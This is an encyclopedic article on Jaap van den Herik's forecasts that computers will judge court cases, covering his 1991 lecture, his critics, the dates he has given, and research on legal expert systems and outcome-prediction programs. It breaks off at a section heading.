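# Jaap van den Herik's forecasts that computers will judge court cases

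## The 1991 lecture and its test for a computer judge

Jaap van den Herik (born 1947) is a Dutch computer scientist and emeritus professor of law and computer science at Leiden University. In his 1991 inaugural lecture there, he asked whether computers can judge court cases and answered yes. By computer judges he meant systems that decide cases themselves rather than advise a human judge. He has returned to the question ever since and has given several dates for when computers will judge cases. Lawyers and fellow AI researchers have argued with him about what computers can do in a courtroom and what courts should let them do.

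Van den Herik studied mathematics in Amsterdam, played competitive chess (rated 2290, well above ordinary club strength) and took his doctorate at Delft in 1983 with a thesis on computer chess, one of the first Dutch theses on artificial intelligence. Maastricht University appointed him professor of computer science in 1987. A year later Leiden gave him a part-time chair in legal informatics, the study of computing in the law. He told Emil Rijcken in *Interview with Jaap van den Herik, Founding Father of the BNVKI* that he knew very little law at the time and needed three years of hard work to understand it properly.

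### From chess to judging

His argument about judges grew out of an older one about chess. In 1978 he told one of his thesis supervisors, the psychologist Adriaan de Groot, that a program would eventually play better than the human world champion. De Groot disagreed. According to van den Herik's *Computers and Intuition*, De Groot argued that intuition is a vital part of chess, that grandmasters play as well as they do because they have it, and that it cannot be programmed, so computers would never play at grandmaster level.

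The two men argued the point in public at the thesis defence on 21 June 1983, which the rector extended by ten minutes so that De Groot could take part. Within weeks De Groot wrote a magazine article on "the blind spot of Van den Herik". Van den Herik adapted the phrase for the title of his 2021 farewell lecture, *De kracht van de blinde vlek* ("the power of the blind spot"). There he recalled answering that intuition rests on unconscious knowledge, which AI has the task of making explicit. His Leiden colleague Aernout Schmidt reports in *Ought Computers Adjudicate?* (2007) that Van den Herik was more careful in 1983, saying only that intuition might enter a program implicitly with its chess knowledge, or that a program might not need intuition at all.

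Whether intuition can be programmed depends partly on how it is defined. De Groot defined it as judging in a manner that "cannot be made explicit", which nearly rules out programming it if programming means writing things down explicitly. Van den Herik preferred the definition of the British AI researcher Donald Michie, who called intuition "rule-based behaviour where the rules are not accessible for consciousness". On Michie's view, the rules exist and someone might find them. When IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, the result refuted De Groot's conclusion but left open which of his premises was wrong. Van den Herik acknowledged that either top-level chess does not require intuition or the program's chess knowledge already contained it. He later concluded that intuition is programmable, though the match alone is equally consistent with top-level chess not requiring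 intuition.

The step from chess to courts seemed small to Van den Herik. Alan Turing had asked in 1950 whether machines can think, and Van den Herik similarly asked whether they can play chess and then whether they can judge court cases. According to his farewell lecture, he knew the idea of a computer judge was audacious and at first kept it to himself. When the chairman of the university board asked him in November 1988 how long he needed to prepare an inaugural lecture, he said three years, although Leiden required new professors to give theirs within one. He spent the time reading legal theory. He also looked for a legal counterpart to De Groot's study of how chess players think, and found surprisingly few books on how judges think.

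Van den Herik delivered the lecture, *Kunnen computers rechtspreken?* ("Can computers judge court cases?"), on 21 June 1991, eight years to the day after the thesis defence. The audience filled the main auditorium, and more people watched by video link in two extra rooms. After the applause, Ferry Feldbrugge, seated among the professors, asked his neighbour, Peter Kooijmans, whom they had appointed now, and Kooijmans assured him that it would all be fine. The next day *De Telegraaf* gave the story three quarters of its front page and *de Volkskrant* a quarter. Van den Herik gave these details thirty years later, and he had heard about the professors' exchange from Kooijmans. Schmidt remembers more shock than debate, and says people objected more to Van den Herik's audacity in raising the question at all than to his arguments.

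### Expert systems and six obstacles

Van den Herik's "yes" in 1991 was limited. One of the lecture's conclusions was that computers can judge in assigned sub-areas of the law. He and Hans Franken, a lawyer who held the neighbouring chair at Leiden, quoted it in May 1992 in *Technologie en recht*, a themed issue of Justitiële Verkenningen, a journal linked to the Dutch Ministry of Justice. They listed thirteen areas in which researchers had built programs, from alimony and student grants to dismissal, rent and parole. Programs for seven of these areas were on sale, and most of the remaining systems were prototypes. They expected lawyers to reply that some of the areas were very small and that much of the work was arithmetic, and they partly agreed.

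These programs were expert systems, also called knowledge systems, which apply rules written down by human specialists. A builder turns the conditions in a statute into if-then rules, the user enters the facts, and the program applies the rules to reach a result. In his 2007 fictional dialogue *A Coffeehouse Conversation on the Van den Herik Test*, Bart Verheij explains that expert systems do best where the rules are already precise and explicit, as in social security and welfare. Verheij, an AI researcher at Groningen, had written his doctorate under Van den Herik.

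Other legal standards are vague norms whose application is left to judgment, such as "suitable work" in unemployment law and the Dutch requirement that contracts have reasonable and fair consequences. The lawyer in Verheij's dialogue calls this vagueness an asset that the law needs, not a result of sloppy drafting. Ordinary words can also be hard to apply because of what legal theorists call open texture, meaning that nobody has fixed their exact limits in advance. The standard example, from a debate between H.L.A. Hart and Lon Fuller, is the rule that no vehicles are permitted in the park. A program can apply that rule instantly once it knows that something is a vehicle. A car plainly is one, but it is much less clear how to treat a bicycle, a mobility scooter, or a working army truck that someone wants to display as a war memorial. The rule contains no further rule for deciding these cases,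 so the difficult part of the work comes before the part that an expert system does well.

In 1991 Van den Herik himself named four obstacles: vague norms, open texture, interpretation and system maintenance. Interpretation means settling what a legal text means for the case at hand, and maintenance is needed because a program built on this year's law must be revised when the law changes. In a 1999 chapter with the more confident title *Computers kunnen rechtspreken* ("Computers can judge court cases"), he added the creation of law and empathy.

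Courts sometimes create law, and this is the most direct obstacle for a program built to follow rules. Schmidt recounts that in 1921 the Dutch Supreme Court ruled that a person could steal electricity, although the criminal code treated only the taking of tangible objects as theft. A program that followed the established reading would have acquitted the defendant. Schmidt doubts that much would have been lost, because the legislature could then have amended the statute. Verheij argues that lawyers cannot predict landmark rulings either, so it would be odd to demand that of a machine. He asks instead that the machine be able to decide such a case acceptably. He does not think this is easy, because almost any human activity can end up in court, and he therefore expects a computer judge to be as hard to build as any artificial intelligence.

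### Three months of flawless advice

Verheij and Schmidt both cite page 33 for the lecture's best-known sentence, which Franken and Van den Herik repeated in Dutch in 1992. It begins "Na drie maanden feilloos advies is de computer de rechter". In full, it means that after three months of flawless advice the computer is the judge, whatever the computer and the human judge it has been advising may think about it. Verheij named this the Van den Herik test, by analogy with the Turing test, which a machine passes if people talking to it cannot tell it from a human.

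The analogy is loose because Turing's criterion is resemblance to a person, while Van den Herik's is freedom from error. His sentence also combines two claims: that three months of flawless advice show a computer to be competent at judging, and that this competence makes it the judge without anyone having to appoint it. Someone could accept either claim and reject the other.

Competence is harder to judge in law than in chess, where the rules decide who has won. Legal questions can have more than one answer, as Verheij points out in *A Second Coffeehouse Conversation on the Van den Herik Test*, a sequel from 2021, and earlier decisions are regularly found wrong on appeal. So someone has to grade the computer's advice. If the judge who receives it does the grading, "flawless" may mean little more than that the judge agreed each time, and a program could earn that label by copying the judge's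 habits. If several lawyers grade it and disagree with one another, no computer or human judge could satisfy them all for three months. The trial's length is also a weakness, because a program that handles alimony might see only routine cases in that time. Van den Herik conceded part of this when he told Rijcken that there is as yet no formal definition of what makes a computer qualified.

In *Chief Justice Robots* (2019), the American law professor Eugene Volokh proposes a standard that avoids some of these problems. He compares the program with the people it would replace instead of demanding perfection. In his test, for example, ten average performers and one program carry out the same ten tasks, and a panel of experts grades the results without knowing which are the program's. The program passes if it does at least as well as the average performer. When the task is judging, the experts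 grade written opinions by how persuasive they find them. Volokh requires opinions with reasons because he does not think bare outcomes would be credible. The comparison group depends on the post, so a candidate for the Supreme Court has to match experienced appellate judges, not the average trial judge.

Volokh's criterion handles disagreement better than "flawless" does, because the graders need not be unanimous and the human competitors face the same graders. But it measures persuasiveness rather than correctness. Volokh's defence is that panelists who find an argument persuasive have thereby concluded that its result is right. That is true of what they believe, but a skilled writer can persuade people of something false, and a program selected for persuasion might become very good at it. Volokh limits the criterion to questions of law and its application, and wants a different test for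 finding facts. *Can judging be automated?* (Axios, 2018) reports a split among experts, some of whom doubt that matching human work is enough when the machine does not think as a person does.

### Advice, judgment and authority

Even perfect advice may fall short of judgment, especially when it only forecasts the outcome. A court has to justify its decision to the parties, and a correct forecast contains no justification. Verheij discusses a program that predicts rulings of the European Court of Human Rights using machine learning, in which a program finds patterns in past data instead of following rules written by people. In February 2021 it got 14 of 23 cases right. Guessing "violation" every time would have got 18. One month of cases is too few to rank the two methods, but the comparison shows that a respectable score is possible without reading the case files.

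An expert system can do better here, because it can display the rules it applied. Franken and Van den Herik wrote in 1992 that a judge who consults an alimony program stays responsible for the ruling, whatever the program suggests. They proposed allowing computers only as decision support for the time being, and noted that this did not differ in principle from the view of the justice minister, Ernst Hirsch Ballin, who would allow computers an advisory role at most. They added that Van den Herik had not withdrawn his test.

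The 1992 article uses a chess example to make the case for letting skill decide. If Kasparov and an ordinary league player formed a team and consulted on every move, Kasparov would rightly take few of his partner's suggestions. The same reasoning suggests that a human pilot or judge should not be able to overrule a program that is as far ahead of them. Franken and Van den Herik did not fully accept that conclusion. They thought it wrong, at that time, to take responsibility for an aircraft wholly away from its pilot, but left open whether it would remain wrong. Their example shows why a team should listen to its stronger player, but who has the right to make the moves is a separate question.

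Schmidt objects to this jump. He argues that the test is a prediction about how institutions will react to computers, not a claim about what computers can do, and that chess doesn't support it, because people still hold tournaments for people long after programs became strong. (His own English version has the computer "become" the adjudicator after three months, where the Dutch has "is", which makes the prediction easier to see.) He adds that Dutch law implicitly requires human judges, since nobody can take up the post without a certificate of good conduct. He doesn't consider this a lasting barrier, because legislatures can change laws, but in that case the legislature makes the computer a judge. In Volokh's proposal, too, a good record is a reason to appoint the computer, and its power comes from the appointment. If programs that draft opinions keep persuading the judges they work for,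 he would promote them to decision-makers, as a court system might promote a magistrate. He accepts that this would probably require amending the federal and state constitutions.

Verheij's teaching slides, *Kunnen computers rechtspreken?*, which share the lecture's title, offer three criteria for whether computers can judge. The first is legal authority, which computers have as soon as someone gives them the power to judge. The second is likeness to a human judge, which requires them to judge the way a human does. The third is legal correctness, which requires their decisions to be right in law. Van den Herik's test starts from correctness and ends with a claim about authority without connecting the two. Even a perfect program would only be an adviser until someone gave it judicial power, which a parliament could also give to a bad program.

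Van den Herik has since moved somewhat closer to his critics on this point. He told Rijcken that he expects computers to perform legal tasks at least as well as people, but that he cannot predict whether they will replace judges, because society and government will decide that.

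## The dates Van den Herik has given

Van den Herik says he cannot predict whether computers will replace judges, but he has often predicted when they will gain particular abilities. His dates range from 2030 to 2984, partly because they do not all refer to the same event. A program might calculate alimony reliably decades before any program can handle any case that comes to court, and a parliament might refuse to appoint even a program that can.

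### 2984, and a question mark that came and went

The most distant date, 2984, comes from Schmidt. He reports that the 1991 lecture concluded, among other things, that computers will one day judge better than human judges. Van den Herik "tentatively mentions the year 2984" for this and is willing to bet on it. Schmidt doesn't explain the choice of year, and he speaks of "several centuries", although 2984 was almost ten centuries away. He writes in the present tense, so the date may come from the lecture or from a later conversation. It is exactly a thousand years after 1984, the title of George Orwell's novel, and Van den Herik may have been joking. The lecture's more modest conclusion, that computers can judge in assigned sub-areas of the law, was about the present and needed no date.

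The title of Van den Herik's 1991 lecture was a question, which he answered yes. In 1999 he turned it into a statement, *Computers kunnen rechtspreken* ("Computers can judge"), for a chapter in a book on private law in the twenty-first century. Three years later, van den Herik and Franken (2002) used a question again for their chapter in a book on information technology for lawyers, *Rechtsprekende computers?* ("Computers that judge?"). Neither chapter title contains a year. The change back to a question is weak evidence that Van den Herik had retreated from his view, because he had also used a question in 1991, and because he wrote the 2002 chapter with Franken, with whom he had already urged caution ten years earlier.

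### Three dates in 2016

In September 2016 Van den Herik told a Dutch mathematics magazine that computers already judge (Jan Beuving, *Het keerpunt van Jaap van den Herik*, 2016). His examples were alimony and applications for citizenship, where he said that the judge follows the computer's decisions. This uses the word "judge" loosely, because a human judge still makes the ruling.

Beuving then asked whether computers could become smarter than people. Van den Herik replied that for now they were only better, but he was convinced that they would become smarter too. He always used to say that this would happen in 2080, which he counted as 65 years away. He added that it might also take 165 years and that Beuving should not hold him to that.

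In *The Future of Ethical Decisions Made by Computers* (2016), Van den Herik and De Laat asked whether computers can outperform the best human judges on moral issues. They concluded that computers would match or surpass people in ethical decisions within two waves of disruptive development, each taking about 25 years, which points to about 2066. Van den Herik told Beuving that he expected computers to be smart before they were ethically mature, yet by his dates they would equal people in ethics some fourteen years before they outsmart us. The contradiction would disappear if he meant that computers would first be smart without being smarter than people. More likely, he meant both years as rough indications and did not check them against each other.

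The nearest date is 2030. It comes from a headline in *Mr.*, a Dutch magazine for lawyers, on 31 October 2016, "In 2030 zullen computers rechtspreken" ("In 2030 computers will judge cases"). Henry Prakken (2018), who works on AI and law at Utrecht and Groningen, quoted it in the law journal *Nederlands Juristenblad* as an example of hype. *Is the Robot Judge Near?* (2020), his English translation of the article, says computers "will decide legal cases". Prakken attributes the claim to Van den Herik but quotes only the headline, so it is unclear which cases Van den Herik meant, whether a human judge would still sign the ruling, and how confident he was. Editors usually write a magazine's headlines, so the unqualified "will" may not be his.

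### Fifty years for ethics, eighty for judges

Van den Herik was more guarded with politicians. For a round table of the Dutch parliament's justice committee on 29 March 2018, he wrote a two-page paper, *Artificial Intelligence in het Recht* (2018), on behalf of eLaw, his research centre at Leiden. He told the committee that AI would soon ("binnenkort") enter adjudication, legislation and administration. His examples for the courts were all forms of decision support, such as finding a precedent or proposing an amount for alimony or personal injury. He wrote that intelligent programs could also help by evaluating decisions, and added in brackets that in fifty years this might include ethical decisions.

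Fifty years from 2018 is 2068, close to the date he had reached with de Laat. The claim is weaker, though, because it concerns evaluating a decision rather than making one, and uses "might" instead of "will". He asked what changes to expect in the next five, ten and fifty years, then limited the rest of the paper to the first five. The paper came only seventeen months after the headline, but it does not forecast a computer judge or mention 2030.

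He named no new year in two podcasts in 2020. The first, which Leiden University announced in *Can computers judge court cases?*, dealt with the continuing relevance of the 1991 lecture. Leiden University's *Jaap van den Herik in Universiteit van Vlaanderen podcast on computers* reports his view in the second, in November, that computer systems can certainly give good judgments by searching judges' decisions in comparable cases, but that a vigilant human eye is still needed. A system that needs this supervision has not yet passed his own test, which is three months of flawless advice.

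The eighty-year forecast comes from his anniversary interview with Rijcken. The Benelux Association for Artificial Intelligence (BNVKI) published the forecast in its *Benelux AI Newsletter Winter 2021* (2021), and Leiden University's *Interview with Jaap van den Herik by BNVKI* reported it in January 2022. Counting from 2021 gives about 2101.

Rijcken credits Van den Herik with predicting in 1991 that machines would judge court cases and replace judges. Asked about this, Van den Herik declined to predict replacement, which he said also depends on society's acceptance. He did predict that computers will match or outdo people at legal tasks, including complex ones, "in the foreseeable future". At the end of the interview he said that "we are still some eighty years from having AI judges", which puts them at about 2101, and that he could think of no argument that would stop them from coming.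 He gave no date for society's acceptance of them.

Van den Herik expects computers to do complex legal work as well as people soon, but AI judges only decades later, probably because he expects more of a judge than good performance on legal tasks. The delay cannot be the time society needs to accept AI judges, since he had just said he could not predict that. Perhaps he considers eighty years foreseeable. Earlier in the interview he also allowed up to eighty years for computers to achieve what he calls the human measure, which means taking individual circumstances into account within the law. He described ethics as "the real issue" and said only that he did not exclude computers handling it by the end of the century. On this reading, an AI judge is a machine that can do all of this, and the two eighty-year forecasts are the same forecast.

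| Statement | Event predicted | His wording | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1991 lecture, as reported in 2007 | Computers judge better than people | "tentatively" | 2984 |
| Magazine interview, September 2016 | Computers are smarter than people | "don't hold me to that" | 2080, or as late as about 2180 |
| Book chapter, 2016 | Computers equal or surpass people in ethical decisions | two waves of "say, 25 years" | About 2066 |
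| Headline in *Mr.*, October 2016 | Computers judge cases | "will" | 2030 |
| Paper for parliament, March 2018 | Programs can evaluate ethical decisions | "in fifty years" this may hold | About 2068 |
| Anniversary interview, 2021 | Computers do legal tasks at least as well as people | "in the foreseeable future" | None |
| Anniversary interview, 2021 | Computers handle ethics, intuition and creativity | "I do not exclude" | By 2100 |
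| Anniversary interview, 2021 | AI judges exist | "some eighty years" | About 2101 |

### Whether 2030 and 2101 can both stand

The two dates are compatible if they refer to different events. Computers might decide simple, high-volume cases on their own by 2030, while a machine that can judge any case and consider the individual person involved might arrive around 2101. This reading would also fit the 1991 lecture, which limited its claim to sub-areas of the law.

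His other statements make this harder to defend. A few weeks before the headline, he had told Beuving that computers were already judging alimony cases. If that counted as judging, 2030 must have been a date for something more ambitious. But in 2021 he told Rijcken that current algorithms were not sufficient for an AI judge and that this would probably take new ways of computing. The statements can be reconciled if he meant that in 2030 computers would issue routine rulings themselves, whereas in 2016 a judge still adopted their figures. That is a sensible forecast, but this reading assumes a distinction he did not draw for Beuving.

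Van den Herik does not seem to have reconciled the dates. He does not mention 2030 in the interview or in his farewell lecture of October 2021, where he said the Dutch judiciary was only beginning to use machine learning and big data. He may have changed his mind, or the headline may have overstated his view.

In 2016 Van den Herik predicted that computers would outsmart people in about 65 years, and in 2021 he predicted AI judges in about 80 years. The later forecast is for a different event, so it does not strictly postpone the earlier one. Both dates fall well beyond his lifetime, and he gave no intermediate steps that would show whether progress is on schedule. When asked about the challenges along the way, he said he could not foresee them all. Most of his readers can expect to check only the 2030 date.

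### Since chatbots became common

The interview appeared about a year before ChatGPT, so the figure of eighty years predates the systems that changed many people's expectations of AI. In April 2022, also before ChatGPT, Leiden University's podcast *Leiden Law Cast* reported him as saying that self-aware computers were still a long way off, and that judicial intuition would be programmable once someone made its many dimensions explicit. He gave no year for AI judges. He was willing to see AI in law banned, with "no hard feelings", if it does not fit our society, as long as nobody hides behind opaque reasoning.

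He has apparently not published a new date since, though *Expanded BioGraphy for EurAI* (2024) lists an invited lecture in Kraków on the history and future of AI.

In March 2025 the science journalist Arnout Jaspers wrote in *Rechtspraak* (2025), an opinion column, that little had come of Van den Herik's forecast so far. He thought it had come too early, because the expert systems of the period turned out to be a dead end. Jaspers now expects that, after extensive testing, a purpose-built system based on a chatbot will write verdicts at least as good as a human judge's. He thinks that within ten years judges who resist will be opposing a change they are unlikely to stop. That puts acceptance around 2035, much closer to the date in the headline than to 2101.

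Jaspers's evidence is thin. He gave ChatGPT an Amsterdam judgment about a newspaper column and told it to write the appeal court's ruling with a different outcome. In about three minutes it produced a credible legal text of roughly a thousand words, but misstated what the lower court had ordered the newspaper to correct. Jaspers had fixed the result in advance, as he acknowledges, so he was testing whether a chatbot can write like a judge, not whether it can decide a case.

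### What the chess forecast is worth

Van den Herik's main credential as a forecaster is that he was right about chess, though his accounts differ on how precise his prediction was. In *Intuition is programmable*, his Tilburg farewell address of January 2016, he recalled telling De Groot in 1978 that his research would lead "over time" to a program stronger than the human world champion. He told Rijcken that at his thesis defence in 1983 he had predicted this would happen "one day". But in his Leiden farewell lecture he said that readers of the thesis had seized on one sentence among its expectations for the future, which predicted that a computer program would play better than the human world champion before the year 2000.

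The accounts do not contradict each other, since he could have put a year in the thesis and left it out in conversation. If the sentence was in the thesis in 1983, it was a bold forecast, made when he could still beat chess programs quite easily himself. The grandmasters Hein Donner and Hans Ree, the former world champion Max Euwe and De Groot did not believe it, and he remembers the grandmaster Genna Sosonko as his only supporter. Four years later he and De Groot debated the question before an audience in Leiden. The chairman declared the vote a tie both before and after the debate, though Van den Herik suspects that De Groot was slightly ahead.

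Deep Blue beat Kasparov on 11 May 1997 by 3½ to 2½, before the deadline. According to Schmidt, Van den Herik also won a bet on the matter with Hans Böhm, another of the doubters. It is less certain that the program was by then the stronger player, because a one-point margin over six games is weak evidence. In 2002 Kasparov's successor, Vladimir Kramnik, drew an eight-game match with the program Fritz. Van den Herik told Rijcken that human superiority ended in 2006, when Deep Fritz beat Kramnik 4–2, but in the Tilburg address he had said that computers had been stronger since Deep Blue's win. By 2015 computers were clearly stronger. He estimated that the leading program was 400 rating points above the world champion, Magnus Carlsen, a gap at which the stronger side can expect to score about 91 per cent.

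This record is some evidence against the argument, made by lawyers, that judging takes a human faculty no program can have. De Groot argued the same about chess, with more expertise than almost anyone, and his conclusion was wrong. But the record contains only one success, in a game with fixed rules and a clear winner.

The record says much less about dates. In chess, Van den Herik had numbers to extrapolate from. The best program of 1966 examined 200 positions per second, and by 1980 a program called Belle examined 160,000. Chess ratings also put programs and people on one scale, on which the 1966 program had managed only 1243. In 1983 a forecaster could at least extend the trend in computing speed. Judges have no ratings, and he had no comparable measurements behind 2030 or 2101. (He has made another dated forecast about chess, that someone will solve the game completely around 2035, which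 will be a fairer test of his timing.)

Chess is no guide to whether people will accept computers as judges. Deep Blue could win its match without anyone's approval, but a computer can't become a judge unless someone appoints it.

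## From written rules to learning from past cases

In 1991, the legal programs on sale applied rules that specialists had written down, and Van den Herik put vague norms such as "suitable work" first on his list of obstacles. He gave this problem to his first doctoral student in Leiden. In his farewell lecture thirty years later, he reviewed 25 dissertations on AI and law that he had supervised. In the early ones, his group moved from writing rules for the computer to drawing on past rulings.

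### Suitable work in seven factors

Unemployed people in the Netherlands can lose benefits if they refuse suitable work, but the courts have to decide which jobs are suitable. In his 1993 thesis, Jaap de Wildt asked whether such rulings can be worked out from the relevant facts alone. He analysed 104 rulings of the Centrale Raad van Beroep, the highest Dutch court for social security. He drew up a detailed model for disputes about pay and the type and level of work, and a smaller one for disputes about location. Seven factors had a significant effect. The resulting knowledge system reached the same outcome as the court in 98 of the 104 cases (94%). Van den Herik considers this a very satisfactory result for a first study.

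How satisfactory the 94% is depends on which cases De Wildt used for the test. Van den Herik mentions no separate test set, so the 98 cases are presumably among the 104 rulings from which De Wildt derived the model. If so, the 94% measures how well the model fits old rulings, which is a poor guide to how well it would predict new ones. A good fit is easy to get with so few cases. Seven yes-or-no factors have 2⁷ = 128 possible combinations, more than there were rulings. A program that stored the outcome for each combination could score close to 100% on the old cases and have no answer for a new combination. De Wildt's model was probably much simpler, which makes this less of a problem, but he would have had to test it on new cases to find out how much less. He could, for example, have derived the model from 80 rulings and tested it on the other 24.

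The figure is also hard to judge without a baseline. If the court had found the work suitable in nine cases out of ten, a program that always answered "suitable" would have scored 90%.

The fit helps answer De Wildt's question. A few factors were enough to describe nearly all the court's rulings on a vague norm, which is evidence against the idea that judges apply such norms by a feeling nobody can write down. The fit is much weaker evidence that a computer can judge. Even at face value, six disagreements with the court in 104 cases would fail Van den Herik's own test of flawless advice, unless the court was wrong in all six.

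De Wildt's program still followed rules, but he had taken them from a statistical study of rulings rather than a specialist's account of the law. Other researchers were already working without written rules. Prakken recalls that in 1991 his colleagues at the Free University in Amsterdam trained neural networks, programs that adjust themselves to examples, on case law about the same norm.

### One model for many norms

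A program that applies the vague norm "suitable work" is no help in applying another, such as "reasonable excuse". Jeanette Quast therefore asked in her 1996 thesis whether a description of how to apply one vague norm could serve for others. Her program, LEIDRAAD, handled any case in stages: opening the case, instructing the user, selecting the points in dispute, reasoning about them, explaining the result and following it up. Van den Herik calls it an unrecognised breakthrough. He cites her doctoral committee's approval and a second place for the best dissertation in the humanities and social sciences at Leiden (the jury awarded no first prize), but neither shows how well the model worked on a second norm.

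Quast assumed that officials applied the law badly and that automation could help. She had good grounds for the first assumption. In his inaugural lecture at Utrecht, *Kunnen computers juridisch argumenteren?*, Prakken (2024) cites Dutch studies from the 1980s and 1990s in which more than half of the decisions on welfare applications had at least one legal defect. Officials struggled with the number of rules and calculations, which computers handle easily.

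He also gives an example of what goes wrong when a program has to apply a vague norm. Under one law, officials had to reject a late application for benefits unless the applicant had a reasonable excuse. The system's designers decided that anyone up to seven days late had a reasonable excuse and that anyone later did not. A computer can count days, but a court would often want to know why the applicant was late. The designers had settled a question of interpretation that was ultimately for the courts.

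### Case-based reasoning

Suppose a judge has accepted an applicant's illness as a reasonable excuse for being late, and the next applicant was late because a child was ill. No written rule settles this, so a lawyer compares the two cases and argues about whether the difference matters. Case-based reasoning is the computer version of this process, in which a program finds similar past cases and adapts their outcomes to the new one.

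Van den Herik's group took it up to deal with unequal sentences. In 1989 the lawyer J.C.M. Leijten had described two almost identical criminal cases, in each of which a grossly negligent driver had killed two children, and which had ended completely differently. In 1993 Eduard Oskamp began work on a sentencing database, with money from the Ministry of Justice's research centre. In his 1998 thesis he presented the general cycle of case-based reasoning, which usually has four steps:

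1. Retrieve the past cases most like the new one. For a driver who has killed someone, the program might compare speed, alcohol and the number of victims.
2. Reuse their outcomes as a proposal, with adjustments for the differences.
3. Revise the proposal. In a court, this is where the judge checks and corrects it.
4. Retain the decided case, so that later searches can find it.

The hard part is deciding what makes two cases alike. A program that ignores alcohol will match a drunk driver with a sober one, and adding more past sentences to the database won't correct that. The last step is also risky, because if judges usually accept the program's proposals, the database will gradually fill with its own suggestions and appear to support them.

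Past cases can also conflict. In a 2005 thesis, Fred Hamburg applied Oskamp's cycle to decisions on euthanasia and argued that two Supreme Court judgments essentially contradicted each other. A program that follows the most similar precedent could give either answer, depending on which judgment it ranked as more similar. Van den Herik accepts Hamburg's finding, but a lawyer who sees a relevant difference in the facts of the two cases may find the judgments consistent.

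### The turn to data

According to Van den Herik, research on case-based reasoning had raised a sensitive issue, because a small difference between cases could produce a large difference in the result. He says that each later study made the power of data clearer, and that data-driven AI took the lead. Prakken attributes the change to the labour the older method required. People had to enter all the knowledge by hand, including the everyday knowledge that lawyers never spell out, so knowledge systems succeeded mainly in small, specialised areas. Machine learning avoids that work, and from about 2010 researchers had far more data and computing power for it, but they often could not explain how a program had reached its result.

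Van den Herik's own students used the new methods for purposes other than building a judge. Stijn Vanderlooy (2009) studied machine learning for law enforcement, Peter de Kock (2014) modelled criminal scenarios to help the police anticipate crimes, and Rob van Eijk (2019) measured how online advertising systems track the readers of newspaper sites. Van den Herik's argument for a judge that learns from data therefore rests largely on other people's work and on what had happened in games.

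In his 2021 interview with Rijcken, he said that AlphaZero, a program that taught itself chess and Go by playing against itself, "did ring a bell for all AI researchers". In 2014 he and three colleagues had won a prize for a similar idea, a chess program that started out knowing only how the pieces move and improved by simulated evolution. Self-teaching is harder to apply to law, because a program can play millions of chess games and learn from the results, but nobody can generate millions of lawsuits together with the right verdicts.

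He also had hopes for the descendants of BERT, a Google language model that learned by filling in missing words. He expected them to do well at games, and mentioned their "great future" when Rijcken asked whether computers could consider a suspect's emotions. He did not think the algorithms of the time were good enough for an AI judge, but he advised against waiting for quantum computers to solve the problem.

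Rijcken asked what a program would do with a case unlike any it had seen. Van den Herik answered that it would use analogy and measures of distance between cases. This is the retrieval step of case-based reasoning again, except that the program might now learn for itself which cases are close. Bex and Prakken, in *Can Predictive Justice Improve the Predictability and Consistency of Judicial Decision-Making?*, point out that closeness in wording can differ from closeness in law. The one-word difference between "the landlord gave notice" and "the landlord gave no notice" may decide a case.

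### Why predicting a decision is not deciding a case

In September 2017 Frits Bakker, then president of the Dutch Council for the Judiciary, suggested automating decisions in routine cases. That December the council's magazine *Rechtspraak* announced, under the headline "Judge versus robot", that it had tested whether a robot can replace a judge. The article is better evidence of the judiciary's interest in the idea than of what programs could do.

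In his early 2018 article, Prakken responded to the general excitement, including the headline about 2030. He thought cases could be fully automated when a computer can establish the facts by itself and nobody needs to interpret them, as with speeding. Many routine cases don't meet these conditions. For example, someone who reports internet fraud describes what happened in ordinary language, and a lawyer has to decide whether that account describes the "cunning tricks" that the law requires.

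His main target was programs that predict outcomes, which many people took as a sign that the robot judge was near. Bex and Prakken (2020), in *The legal prediction industry*, give the fullest version of his objection. It runs roughly as follows:

1. A court has to justify its decision with reasons that count in law.
2. A program for outcome prediction finds features that went together with certain outcomes in past cases, and reports the outcome that usually goes with the features of the new case.
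3. The fact that a feature usually goes with an outcome is not a legal reason for that outcome.
4. So even a correct prediction does not give the court what it needs for a decision.

In their example, a judge thinks it relevant that a defendant would lose his job by going to prison. Unemployment correlates with where people live, so a program may learn to predict prison sentences from addresses. No judge could tell a defendant that he must go to prison because he lives in the Bronx, while his accomplice gets a suspended sentence because he lives on the Upper East Side.

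They add that when a program looks for skin cancer in photographs, a microscope can show whether the program or the doctor was right. A program that predicts court outcomes has no such independent check, because researchers score it against what judges decided. If a judge convicts an innocent person and the program predicted a conviction, the prediction counts as a success. A high score therefore shows that the program's predictions match judges' decisions, including the wrong ones.

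The premise about how predictors work fits programs that count words in judgments of the European Court of Human Rights. In one such program, the phrases that most strongly indicated a violation included "district prosecution office" and "the first applicant", which are no use as legal reasons. The premise fits less well for programs that use legally relevant factors. For American disputes over trade secrets, Kevin Ashley and colleagues had people mark factors such as whether the information gave a competitive advantage and whether anyone had signed a non-disclosure agreement. Their programs predicted 82 to 88% of outcomes correctly and could cite similar precedents as an explanation. But marking the factors takes legal interpretation, so people had done part of the judging before the programs started.

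### The guess that beat the program

Verheij compared two ways of predicting the European Court's rulings in February 2021. Always guessing "violation" was right 78% of the time, and an AI system was right 61% of the time. Bex and Prakken report a similar comparison over a longer period, in which an algorithm scored 75% while the court finds a violation in 76% of cases on average. When researchers trained the algorithm only on cases older than the ones it had to predict, as any real forecast requires, its accuracy fell to between 58 and 68%.

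Always guessing a violation does well because most of the court's judgments find one, but the guess uses nothing from the case file. A legal reason has to connect the outcome to something in the case, such as how long the police held a person without a hearing, and help tell violations from lawful acts. The guess does neither. It was wrong in all five February cases without a violation, and it will be wrong in every such case in future. Accuracy alone is therefore a bad way to compare the guess with the algorithm, and an even worse way to choose a judge. Bex and Prakken don't dismiss the algorithm just for scoring lower, because it can recognise some cases without a violation.

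Bex and Prakken later conceded that a legal system that wanted the fewest errors overall could in principle rely on predictions, if research showed that judges make fewer mistakes on average when they always follow a program than when they study each case. A bank reasons this way about loans. It wants to limit its total losses and accepts that it will turn down some customers who would have repaid. Bex and Prakken think that most legal procedures aim instead at justice in the individual case, and they call the choice between the two aims a matter of legal policy.

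Their objection is weaker than it first appears, because a legislature could relax the demand for reasons in each case. But the research they imagine would be hard to carry out, because counting mistakes requires knowing the right answers independently of what judges decided. Van den Herik's test of flawless advice has the same problem.

### Programs that write out their reasons

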